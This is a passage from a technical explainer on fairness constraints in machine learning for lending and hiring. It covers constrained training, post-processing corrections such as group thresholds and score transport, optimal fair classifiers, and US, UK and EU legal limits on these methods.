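| Plain training | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 | 0.209 |
| Fairness penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.211 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.244 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 | 0.223 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 | 0.212 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.239 |

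The augmented Lagrangian had the best independence but made 3.5 more errors per hundred people than plain training. Its sufficiency was by far the worst, although it had been 0.057 in training. The smoothed version was a better compromise.

The algorithms constrained the groups' average losses, which none of these columns shows. Equal average losses, like equal average logits, don't ensure equal decisions. Switching subgradient satisfied the loss constraint best, but its independence and separation were slightly worse than with plain training.

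The advantage of constrained training over penalties also looks modest in the tuning runs. On validation data, plain training had a loss of 0.406 and an average violation of 0.020. A penalty weight of 1 halved the violation to 0.010 without raising the loss. The augmented Lagrangian reached 0.007, but with a loss of 0.445, and the violations varied by about as much as their averages. For the main comparison, Kliachkin and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 3, which gave a smaller violation (0.004) but a loss of 0.539.

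The second task used data from Virginia and five groups defined by marital status. Each group's average loss had to be within 0.05 of the mean over the groups. Plain training broke this constraint for widowed, divorced and never-married people. A penalised network met all five constraints on the training data, but eventually broke the one for divorced people on test data. The three constrained algorithms tested on this task stayed within the bounds, and Kliachkin and colleagues describe the algorithms' overall performance as comparable to the penalised network's. They report easier tuning as the main benefit, because results depended heavily on the penalty weight and much less on the settings of the constrained methods, especially those of the smoothed augmented Lagrangian.

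### Does any algorithm have a convergence guarantee?

Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm with convergence guarantees for the general problem, which combines three difficulties: the loss and the constraints are both non-convex, both are estimated from samples during training, and networks with the common ReLU function, $\max(0,x)$, have kinks where the gradient jumps.

Each algorithm tested has a convergence proof only for an easier case. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian requires linear constraints, and Stochastic Ghost requires functions without kinks. Switching subgradient allows kinks, but only in functions that become convex when a large enough quadratic is added. $|x|$ meets this condition but $-|x|$, whose kink points upwards, does not, and ReLU networks can produce both. *humancompatible.train* (2025), which presents a software package for constrained training, reports no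 convergence guarantee for the augmented Lagrangian when the loss and constraints are both non-convex and estimated from samples.

Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, transform each constraint with a curve that rises more steeply as the violation grows. Noise from small batches makes the transformed constraint stricter than the original, so a network that satisfies the transformed constraint also satisfies the original. They prove that the expected value of the Lagrangian converges, but do not prove that the network meets the constraints. They also construct a problem with one ReLU and two parameters on which their method, the smoothed augmented Lagrangian and switching subgradient all fail and can stay arbitrarily far from any solution that meets the constraint.

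In Bosák and colleagues' fairness benchmark, which had between 90 and 9,900 constraints, an epoch of constrained training took at most 1.3 times as long as one with a penalty, so running time is not the obstacle. With that many constraints, they consider it impractical to use mixtures of up to $m+1$ networks, where $m$ is the number of constraints. They also discuss theorems that bound how much Lagrangian solutions can violate the constraints, but these apply to exact minimisers of the Lagrangian, not to the networks that training produces.

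*Stochastic Augmented Lagrangian Framework with Second-Order Convergence Guarantees for Nonconvex Expectation-Constrained Optimization* (2026) has the strongest recent result. It covers non-convex losses and constraints estimated from samples. The algorithm is designed to reach a point that nearly meets the constraints and where small changes bring little further improvement. In a test with a fairness constraint, every method compared reached the required precision. But the algorithm relies on second derivatives, which a ReLU network doesn't have at its kinks. The test also constrained predicted probabilities, so a lender using the method would still have to count its actual decisions to check whether they were fair.

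## How does post-processing equalise outcomes after training?

Post-processing starts from a trained network, so it needs no gradients and the lender can work with actual approval rates instead of a surrogate. The simplest version gives each group its own threshold.

In the loan example, the lender approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B. To reach demographic parity, it can rank group B's 200 applicants by score and lower their threshold until 100 pass. (With a tolerance of 5 points, 90 would be enough.) Unlike demographic parity, equal opportunity requires the lender to know who repaid, because it has to rank group B's 100 repayers by score and set the threshold at the 70th to match group A's true positive rate of 70%.

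Equalized odds is harder to achieve because moving a threshold changes a group's true and false positive rates together, so matching one across groups usually leaves the other unequal. Hardt and colleagues address this by randomising some decisions.

### A linear programme for decisions

Suppose the lender has kept only the network's decisions, not its scores. Any new rule can then depend only on an applicant's group and original decision, so four probabilities describe it completely. Let $a_1$ be the chance of a loan for someone in group A whom the network approved, and $a_0$ the chance for someone in group A whom it refused. Let $b_1$ and $b_0$ be the same for group B. Equalized odds requires

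$$0.7a_1+0.3a_0=0.5b_1+0.5b_0,$$

$$0.167a_1+0.833a_0=0.1b_1+0.9b_0.$$

The first line equates the true positive rates and the second the false positive rates. The expected number of mistakes is also linear in the four probabilities, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly.

The solution is easy to see on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical one. Group A starts at (16.7%, 70%). Withdrawing some approvals by lottery moves it along a straight line towards (0, 0), and approving some refused applicants by lottery moves it towards (100%, 100%). Group B starts at (10%, 50%) and can move in the same ways. Group A's line down to the origin crosses group B's line up to (100%, 100%) where

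$$4.2x=0.5+\tfrac{5}{9}(x-0.1),$$

which gives a false positive rate of 12.2% and a true positive rate of 51.2%. This is the best point that both groups can reach. The lender gets there by keeping 73% of group A's approvals and approving 2.4% of the people it had refused in group B.

About 107 people in group A lose their loans, and three to four in group B gain one. The number of approved repayers falls from 350 to about 256 in group A and rises from 50 to about 51 in group B. The error rate rises from 26% to 34.1%.

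The solution also depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. The calculation above weights wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals equally. If a wrongful refusal had more than 1.2 times the weight of a wrongful approval, the best rule satisfying equalized odds would be to approve everyone. If a wrongful approval had more than 6.3 times the weight of a wrongful refusal, it would be to refuse everyone.

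Equal opportunity does not require the second equation, so the lender instead leaves group A's decisions unchanged and approves 40% of the refused applicants in group B. This raises group B's true positive rate to 70%. The error rate rises only to 27.6%, but 46 of group B's 100 defaulters now get loans.

### Why scores do better than decisions

A lottery treats all refused applicants alike, whether they missed the threshold narrowly or by a long way. With the network's scores, the lender can tell them apart and offer loans to near misses first. Suppose 60 of the 140 refused applicants in group B were near misses, and half of them would repay. The best point that both groups can reach then moves to a false positive rate of 37.5% and a true positive rate of 77.5%, and the error rate falls from 34.1% to 28.5%.

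| Expected number approved | Original decisions | Equalized odds, decisions only | Equalized odds, near misses known | Equal opportunity, decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repays (of 500) | 350 | 256.1 | 387.5 | 350 |
| A, defaults (of 300) | 50 | 36.6 | 112.5 | 50 |
| B, repays (of 100) | 50 | 51.2 | 77.5 | 70 |
| B, defaults (of 100) | 10 | 12.2 | 37.5 | 46 |
| Error rate | 26.0% | 34.1% | 28.5% | 27.6% |

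With full scores, the lender can plot an ROC curve for each group, showing the false and true positive rates at every threshold. A set of decisions gives only one point on this curve. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender picks a point on or below every group's curve. A group whose curve passes through that point needs one threshold. For any other group, the lender uses two thresholds, approving everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one and deciding at random for those in between. Equal opportunity doesn't require random decisions if the scores are continuous.

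Because the chosen point can't lie above any group's curve, the group with the least informative scores limits how well the lender can do for everyone. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed a lender who profits from a loan if the chance of default is below 18%. The lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single threshold for everyone, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. The scores predicted default best for white people, but the lender could not use that extra accuracy under equalized odds.

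### Moving scores to a common distribution

Group thresholds equalise outcomes for only one set of decisions. If the lender later changes its threshold, or if a score directly determines an interest rate or a wage, it may be better for the scores to have the same distribution in every group. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) describes the standard procedure in three steps: learn each group's score distribution, find a common distribution close to all of them, and move each group's scores to it while changing them as little as possible.

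Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, derived the best way to do this when the cost is the squared change in score. An applicant from group $s$ with score $f$ gets the new score

$$g=\sum_{s'}p_{s'}\,Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f)\big).$$

Here $F_s(f)$ is the applicant's rank, the share of their own group with a score of at most $f$. $Q_{s'}$ gives the score at that rank in group $s'$, and $p_{s'}$ is that group's share of the population. If group A is 80% of the population with a median score of 0.60, and group B is 20% with a median of 0.45, both medians move to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.57.

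The formula follows from two facts. First, the way to turn one distribution of numbers into another with the least total squared change keeps everyone in the same order, so people at the same rank in their groups must end up with the same score. Second, the number with the smallest weighted squared distance to several others is their weighted average. The resulting common distribution is the Wasserstein barycentre of the paper's title.

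This closes the gap in the earlier example, where one group had logits of (1, 1, 1, −3) and the other had (−1, −1, −1, 3). Sorting both groups and averaging at each rank gives (−2, 0, 0, 2) for each, so their approval rates match at every threshold. The three people in the first group who all had a logit of 1 now have logits of 0, 0 and 2. Chzhen and colleagues break such ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise.

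The transport method was tested on five datasets. One was used to predict young people's school grades, with race as the group attribute. When a random forest, which averages many decision trees, made the predictions, the share predicted to fall below a given grade differed between the groups by up to 55 percentage points. Transport cut this maximum gap to 3 points but raised the mean squared error from 0.055 to 0.070. The best competing method for random forests had a gap of 7 points and an error of 0.065.

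For decisions among several classes, *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) transports scores directly to decisions. If an applicant will repay with probability $r$, approving them has an expected error of $1-r$ and refusing them $r$. Approving a group's highest scorers therefore gives the lowest expected error for a fixed approval share, so with two classes transport reduces to a score threshold for each group. With more classes, a linear programme jointly chooses each group's rates and the assignment of people to classes.

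### Constraining only the average

Some methods constrain average scores, which is a weaker requirement and changes the scores less. Suppose the lender wants the closest set of scores, in squared distance, whose group means differ by at most $\varepsilon$. This is a projection. Let $z_i$ be the original scores, $z_i'$ the new ones, $n_A$ and $n_B$ the group sizes, and $d$ the original gap, with group A's mean higher and $d>\varepsilon$. The solution uses up the whole tolerance, so it minimises

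$$\sum_i(z_i'-z_i)^2+\mu\,(\bar z_A'-\bar z_B'-\varepsilon)$$

for some Lagrange multiplier $\mu$. Setting the derivative for each person to zero gives $z_i'-z_i=-\mu/(2n_A)$ in group A and $+\mu/(2n_B)$ in group B. Everyone in a group therefore moves by the same amount. The two shifts together have to close a gap of $d-\varepsilon$, which determines $\mu$:

$$\text{shift}_A=-\frac{n_B}{n_A+n_B}(d-\varepsilon),\qquad \text{shift}_B=+\frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B}(d-\varepsilon).$$

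If group A is four times as large as group B, the gap between them is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.1, group A moves by −0.08 and group B by +0.32. Group B moves four times as far because it has a quarter as many people. The average squared change is 0.0256 per person, compared with 0.04 if each group moved by 0.2. FairProp applies this shift, with zero tolerance, to each layer of a graph network.

Adding a constant to a group's scores affects decisions in the same way as changing its threshold. A threshold of 0 on the shifted scores is equivalent to a threshold of 0.08 on group A's original scores and −0.32 on group B's. These thresholds depend only on the groups' average scores, so approval rates can still differ.

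The formula also assumes that scores can take any value. If they are probabilities, adding 0.32 to a score of 0.9 gives 1.22, which is above 1. When scores must stay between 0 and 1, some can't move the full distance, so the others have to move further.

Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, avoid this problem by measuring change with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, instead of squared distance. Their constraints are also linear in average scores, and they find the new scores in closed form. For equal averages, setting the derivative to zero gives

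$$r'=r-c\,r'(1-r'),$$

where $r$ is the old probability, $r'$ the new one and $c$ a constant for the group. The change is largest near one half and vanishes at 0 and 1. With $c=0.4$, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.40 and one of 0.95 becomes 0.92. A convex optimisation problem finds the constants.

### The best possible fair classifier

All these methods accept the network's scores as given. A natural benchmark is the most accurate classifier that anyone could build under the constraint, given perfect knowledge of the population. Hardt and colleagues proved that it needs only two facts about an applicant: the group and the true probability of repayment given the features and group. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, worked out its exact form. For demographic parity, it approves an applicant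 whose probability of repayment exceeds

$$\frac12+\frac{t}{2p_A}\;\text{ in group A,}\qquad \frac12-\frac{t}{2p_B}\;\text{ in group B,}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares and $t$ is the value closest to zero that brings the gap within the tolerance. (A corollary in the paper leaves the 2 out of these denominators, which would double the shifts.)

Approving someone with repayment probability $\eta$ changes the expected number of errors by $1-2\eta$ and the group's approval rate by an amount inversely proportional to the group's size. If $t$ is the penalty per unit of gap, the lender should approve people in group A only when $2\eta-1$ exceeds $t/p_A$. With $t=0.08$, the thresholds are 55% for group A and 30% for group B. As in the projection, the smaller group's shift is four times as large, here measured from a threshold of 50%.

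Zeng and colleagues also proved that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted gap. Reducing the gap from 10 points to 5 therefore raises this error by at least as much as reducing it from 15 to 10.

They reach this optimum with all three families of methods. If $h$ is the desired threshold for a group:

- The pre-processing method resamples the data, multiplying the share of the group's repayers by $1-h$ and the share of its defaulters by $h$. A classifier with an ordinary 50% threshold on the new data then has a threshold of $h$ on the original population.
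- The in-processing method makes wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals carry different costs in each group, which moves the thresholds in the same way.
- The post-processing method estimates each applicant's probability of repayment once, then searches for the single number $t$.

By the same calculation, the reweighing formula of Kamiran and Calders amounts to thresholds of 53% for group A and 40% for group B. Those thresholds depend on the base rates, not on the lender's tolerance. The resampling method adjusts to the tolerance by training a classifier, measuring its gap, changing $t$ and repeating. But this works only if the altered data changes the classifier's behaviour, which may not happen in very large networks, for the same reasons that weights lose their effect. Post-processing avoids both that problem and the repeated training.

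If the lender can't use the group when making decisions, the optimal threshold depends on the probability $q$ that an applicant belongs to group A, given their features. For demographic parity, the rule has the same form as the one Song and colleagues derived for the covariance penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend this to any number of classes and groups in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*. For demographic parity, their classifier adds a correction to the probability of each class, based on the person's probability of belonging to each group, and picks the class with the highest total. The exact solution may need to break ties at random, so they add an entropy term that replaces the hard choice with smoothly varying probabilities. They develop in-processing and post-processing versions and prove that each approaches the optimum as the amount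 of data grows.

### Accurate scores and enough data

Xian and colleagues prove that their method meets the demographic parity tolerance whatever scores it starts from, provided the lender knows how those scores are distributed in each group. The accuracy of the scores affects only the error rate. If the predicted probabilities of repayment are off by 3 percentage points on average, the error rate is at most 6 percentage points above the best possible under the constraint. If the scores are calibrated within each group, no other fair classifier that uses only the scores and the group can do better. Hardt and colleagues prove a similar bound for equalized odds. If the false positive and false negative rates are within 1 percentage point of the ideal score's at every threshold and in every group, the extra loss is at most 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

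Equal opportunity and equalized odds require labels at this stage, but demographic parity doesn't, so the lender can set the correction for it using applicants whose outcomes it never learned. In all cases, the data should be separate from the training data. A network that fits every training label gives repayers in the training data scores near 1 and defaulters scores near 0, so the lender would learn little about new applicants from thresholds chosen on those scores.

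The lender also has to estimate each group's distribution from a finite sample of the population it will serve. Chzhen and colleagues show that, for any starting model, the resulting gap at its largest across thresholds, averaged over possible samples, is at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of people in the smaller group's sample. With 200 people from group B, this bound is 42 points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Lowering it to 5 points takes about 14,400 people from each group. The gaps in the experiments were far smaller than the bound, which has to cover every possible distribution.

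For $k$ classes, Xian and colleagues bound the excess over the tolerance by a term of order $\sqrt{k/N}+k/N$, ignoring logarithms, where $N$ is again the size of the smallest group's sample. In their experiments, the tolerance controlled the gap almost exactly on tasks with plenty of data. A gap remained when they predicted five income brackets for five racial groups, probably because the smallest groups had too few people.

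Two papers from 2026 give rates for other versions of fair regression. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, equalise the distributions only at chosen points, such as the median wage or a lending cut-off, because matching them everywhere can cost a lot of accuracy. Their predictor picks each output from a grid of $K$ values. With $N$ unlabelled people in total, the average violation is at most of order

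$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{K^2}{N},$$

whatever the starting model. The second term makes a fine grid expensive. With 10,000 people and 10 grid values, both terms are 0.01, but with 100 grid values the second is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A coarse grid has its own cost, since rounding adds prediction error of order $1/K$.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, require parity among people with the same underlying ability, which they assume the lender can work out from the features and the group. They divide ability into intervals and apply score transport within each. Narrower intervals contain more similar people, but fewer of them. With the best width, the bound on their measure of unfairness, a squared transport distance between the groups' scores, falls as $(\log n/n)^{1/3}$ for $n$ people. Ignoring the logarithm,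 halving this bound takes eight times as much data, while halving one that falls as $1/\sqrt n$ takes four times as much. They prove that, up to logarithms, no method that is almost fair in this sense can reduce its extra prediction error at a faster rate.

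## What does correcting a finished network cost, and when is it allowed?

Post-processing can bring almost any network within the tolerance, but most methods use only the network's output and the applicant's group. If a fair decision depends on information the output leaves out, the correction can't recover it. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed a case in which the corrected predictor is no better than a coin toss, although an accurate fair rule exists.

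### A case where correction fails

In a new example, half of 1,000 loan applicants will repay. Group A contains 95% of the repayers and 5% of the defaulters, and group B contains the rest. In both groups, 90% of the repayers and 10% of the defaulters have high incomes. Income predicts repayment well, but group membership predicts it slightly better.

| Applicants | Number | Chance of repaying | Most accurate decision | Decision by income alone |
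|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high income | 430 | 99.4% | approve | approve |
| A, low income | 70 | 67.9% | approve | refuse |
| B, high income | 70 | 32.1% | refuse | approve |
| B, low income | 430 | 0.6% | refuse | refuse |

The most accurate rule approves all of group A and none of group B. It is wrong for 5% of applicants and violates equalized odds as badly as any rule can. Because everyone within a group got the same decision, the lender can correct the rule only by choosing one approval probability per group. A group's true positive rate then equals its approval probability, so equalized odds requires the same probability for both groups. Whatever that probability is, the lender is wrong for half of the applicants. Deciding by income alone satisfies equalized odds exactly and is wrong for only 10%.

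The failure has two causes. First, training discarded the information about income. This happens if training minimises the error rate or the hinge loss used in support vector machines, because the best output under either is only yes or no. It also happens with squared error if the model is too limited. For example, a linear model restricted to one input uses the group, because that gives an average squared error of 0.0475, against 0.09 for income. After correction, the error is 0.25, the same as predicting one half for everyone. Second, the correction uses only the output and the group, so it can't recover the information about income.

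The example is extreme, since few real groups predict the label better than every other feature. If the group predicted the wrong label for 20% of people and income did for 40%, the corrected rule would still be wrong half the time, but the income rule only 40% of the time. The model also received the group as an input. Without it, the model would have used income and needed no correction, though a feature that closely tracks the group would cause the same problem.

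The comparison also assumes that the lender can find the best classifier under the constraint, but Woodworth and colleagues prove that this is computationally hard in general. Their own method trains with an approximate constraint and then corrects the result on fresh data, so they accept correction but object to relying on it alone.

### Would a large network avoid the problem?

Hardt and colleagues showed that correction is optimal if the first model has learned the true probabilities. Woodworth and colleagues accept this result and extend it to models trained with any strictly convex loss. In the table above, a lender that kept the repayment probabilities could reproduce the income rule exactly by setting a threshold of 80% for group A and 20% for group B.

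A large network trained on plenty of data with the usual classification loss should come close to this case, because it has the capacity to use both inputs and its loss rewards accurate probabilities rather than just correct decisions. This is the best argument for correcting a network after training, and it makes the construction less worrying for large networks than for small linear models.

Besides being well calibrated, the scores must separate repayers from defaulters within each group. The one-input model above outputs 95% for everyone in group A and 5% for everyone in group B. These figures match the actual group averages, so the model is perfectly calibrated within each group, but correcting it still produces a lottery because everyone in a group has the same score.

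A network may fail to do this for a group with few training records, or if strong regularisation or small size makes it ignore weaker features. The argument also fails if a vendor supplies only decisions, or if the population has changed since training. Woodworth and colleagues add that no finite sample is enough to learn the true probabilities for every distribution. Troxell and colleagues also worry that a network may not generalise well if the constraint is imposed only after training.

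### Letting the correction see the features

The other way out is to give the correction more information. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, leave the trained network $f$ alone and add a second, usually much simpler, function $T$ of the applicant's features to its score. They fit $T$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(f(x_i)+T(x_i),\,f(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\hat g(f+T).$$

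The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second can be any fairness penalty designed for training, so an in-processing method can be used for post-processing.

With least squares, closeness to the old scores can be used in place of accuracy. A linear model's average squared error on the training data equals the best linear model's error plus the average squared difference between their predictions. The best model's error is fixed, so a lender who adds a fairness penalty gets the same solution whether they minimise the error or the difference. Ţifrea and colleagues prove this equivalence for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, for any fairness penalty and weight, but they don't prove it for neural networks.

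A correction of this kind would fix the one-input model. Suppose $T$ can use income and group, the distance is squared error, and the lender requires scores to satisfy equalized odds. Of the scores that meet this requirement, the closest to the original 95% and 5% are 82% for high incomes and 18% for low ones. Applying a threshold of one half to these scores gives the income rule.

In experiments on several datasets, adding a linear $T$ to a three-layer network gave about the same trade-offs between fairness and error as retraining the whole network with the penalty. On census data, tracing the full trade-off curve took 11.7 minutes instead of 85.4 with one penalty, and 14.8 instead of 113.4 with another. The method still uses a soft penalty, so $\lambda$ doesn't set a tolerance, but searching for a suitable $\lambda$ takes much less time.

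FRAPPÉ had a larger advantage when few training records included a group label. A large network can satisfy the penalty on those few people without becoming fairer to others, and stopping training early enough to prevent this made its predictions worse. With very few group labels, penalised training did little or no better than a crude baseline that gave the favourable outcome to a random share of people. FRAPPÉ kept prediction error low because it trained the main network on all the data and needed group labels only to train the small correction.

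### Three practical objections

Unlike FRAPPÉ, group thresholds and most other corrections require knowing each new applicant's group. Asking for someone's ethnicity before scoring their credit is often impractical, and Ţifrea and colleagues also advise against guessing it, because of ethical concerns and errors in the data. Organisations sometimes don't hold group data. *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) attributes this partly to misconceptions about whether the law allows organisations to use it for audits.

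Guessing applicants' groups can also partly undo the correction. In the original loan example, the lender reached equal opportunity by approving 40% of the group B applicants it had refused. Suppose it infers the group and is wrong for 20% of applicants in each group, with the same error rate for those who would repay and those who wouldn't. Group B's true positive rate then reaches 66% instead of 70%, and group A's rises to 72.4% because some of its refused applicants are mistaken for group B and approved. The gap is 6.4 points, above the 5-point tolerance.

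Another objection is that randomised corrections can treat identical applicants differently. The equalized odds correction in the loan example uses a lottery to keep 73% of the network's approvals in group A. If the network approved two identical applicants in that group, there is a 39% chance that one gets a loan and the other doesn't. A lender can make the draw repeatable so that nobody gains by applying again, but this doesn't give the rejected applicant a better reason for the refusal. US lenders must state specific reasons for a refusal, and the result of a lottery is unrelated to the applicant's creditworthiness.

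Exact equality may require some randomness. If one group has two repayers and another has three, the possible true positive rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second. Without a lottery, the rates match only if the lender approves all the repayers or none. Woodworth and colleagues note that for many distributions and model classes, the only deterministic rules that satisfy equalized odds give everyone the same decision. Tolerating some gap between the rates reduces the need for a lottery, and using scores confines the lottery to people near the thresholds.

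When a projection is computed separately for each batch, an applicant's result also depends on who else is in the batch. Suppose an applicant in group B has a logit of −0.10, the approval threshold is 0 and four-fifths of each batch belongs to group A. If the groups' average logits differ by 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.1, the projection adds 0.32 to the applicant's logit, and the lender approves the loan. In a batch where the averages differ by only 0.2, it adds 0.08, and the lender refuses the loan even though the applicant's record is the same.

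The lender can avoid this by calculating the shifts once on a large sample and keeping them fixed, which amounts to a fixed threshold for each group. But a later batch may then exceed the tolerance.

| Method | Needs the new applicant's group | Uses a lottery | Depends on other applicants in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained with a penalty | No | No | No |
| Mixture of networks | No | Yes | No |
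| FRAPPÉ | No | No | No |
| Fixed threshold per group | Yes | No | No |
| Equalized odds correction | Yes | Usually | No |
| Projection of each batch | Yes | No | Yes |

### US employment law

The first column of the table matters most legally, because using past applicants' groups to build a model is different from using a new applicant's group to decide about them.

Subsection (l) of 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2, which Congress added in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, bans the second use in employment tests. An employer may not adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of "employment related tests" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban followed a dispute over within-group norming, which, like the first step of score transport, replaced each applicant's score with their rank among people of the same race. Portland State University's course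 outline *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* dates a legal challenge to this practice to 1986.

The statute doesn't define an employment-related test, so it is unclear whether a network that scores CVs counts as one. An employer that sets a separate threshold for each race would therefore be taking a large legal risk.

Training one network with a fairness constraint and giving everyone the same cut-off is easier to defend legally than setting a different cut-off for each group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded promotion exam results because of their racial pattern. But it accepted that, while designing a test, an employer may consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity. Constrained training is more like designing a test than changing its results, though this is an argument by analogy, and the Court did not rule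 on neural networks.

### US credit law

Until 2026, Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included an "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed this test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on July 21, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

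The change did not make group-specific thresholds lawful. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* notes that the ban on disparate treatment remains, and a lower threshold for one race treats applicants differently because of race. The CFPB also narrowed the exception for special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups. Lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. The rule therefore gives lenders less legal reason to close a gap between groups and fewer lawful ways to close it by treating groups differently.

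FRAPPÉ avoids an explicit group threshold, but it may still raise the same legal problem. On census data, its correction was strongly correlated with marital status and family relationships, even among people of the same sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also prohibits discrimination based on marital status, so a US lender would have to check which features the correction relies on.

These rules may change again, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29 to overturn the CFPB's changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second such suit.

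Disparate impact also remains a basis for liability under some state laws and under the Fair Housing Act, which covers residential mortgages (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). Lenders can therefore face conflicting requirements. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block a New Jersey rule on disparate impact, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026). A model trained with a constraint but without the group as an input might reduce the disparity without using anyone's race in the decision, though it is less certain that a court would accept it.

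### UK and EU law

UK law also limits group-specific corrections. Waller and colleagues warn that the Equality Act prohibits changing an outcome because of someone's group, even to help a disadvantaged group, except in special cases.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender comparing men with women faces only the ordinary data protection rules, though equality law still applies.

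The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process special-category data to correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It justifies this by calling bias detection and correction a substantial public interest, one of the GDPR's grounds for allowing such processing. The amendments have been in force since July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

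The permission is narrow. The processing must be strictly necessary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* gives the conditions in full:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
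- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not do.

The article permits organisations covered by the extension to correct bias but does not require them to. Providers of high-risk systems have a duty to address bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk obligations for systems listed in Annex III of the Act from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Annex III includes systems used in recruitment and systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

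These conditions are easier to meet for a correction that a lender sets up once than for one that needs each applicant's ethnicity. To train a constrained network or fit FRAPPÉ's correction, a lender can collect ethnic data for a sample, use it and delete it. Thresholds that depend on ethnicity require the data for every new applicant for as long as the system runs. A lender could argue that each decision is a new act of bias correction, but it would have to explain why a method that doesn't need every applicant's ethnicity was not enough. Even if the lender may process the data, equality law might not allow different thresholds for different ethnic groups. A lender that uses ethnic data only in training also has to justify collecting it again to check later whether the gap has returned.

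## Can the constraint be built into the network as a layer?

A correction applied only after training can discard what the network learned, because the training loss was computed without it. Troxell and colleagues use the projection as the network's final layer throughout training, so gradient descent lowers the loss of the corrected scores rather than the raw ones.

The layer takes the raw scores $z$ of a whole batch and returns

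$$g(z)=\arg\min_{y}\;\|y-z\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ay\le b.$$

Each row of $Ay\le b$ is one linear limit on the batch's scores. A row limits the gap between two groups' average scores if it has $1/n_A$ for each member of group A, $-1/n_B$ for each member of group B, and $\varepsilon$ on the right-hand side. A second row with the coefficients' signs reversed and the same $\varepsilon$ covers gaps in the other direction. Further rows can add more group attributes, keep every score within a range, or compare only people with the same label, which gives a version of equalized odds for average scores. With one limit on two groups, the adjusted scores are given by the pair of constant shifts from the section on post-processing, but with several limits a solver has to find them.

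### How gradients pass through the layer

Training needs to know how the corrected scores change when the raw scores change. The layer usually has no explicit formula, but its solution satisfies known equations, and those can be differentiated. Let $A$ now contain only the rows for active limits, meaning those that hold with equality. Minimising half the squared distance gives

$$y=z-A^{\top}\lambda,\qquad Ay=b,$$

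where $\lambda$ holds the Lagrange multipliers. After a small change $dz$, both equations must still hold, so $dy=dz-A^{\top}d\lambda$ and $A\,dy=0$. Eliminating $d\lambda$ gives

$$dy=\big(I-A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}A\big)\,dz.$$

The matrix in brackets is the layer's Jacobian. The layer relies on general-purpose software for this kind of differentiation. Amos, Agrawal and colleagues made that software available for the common deep learning frameworks in *Differentiable convex optimization layers*.

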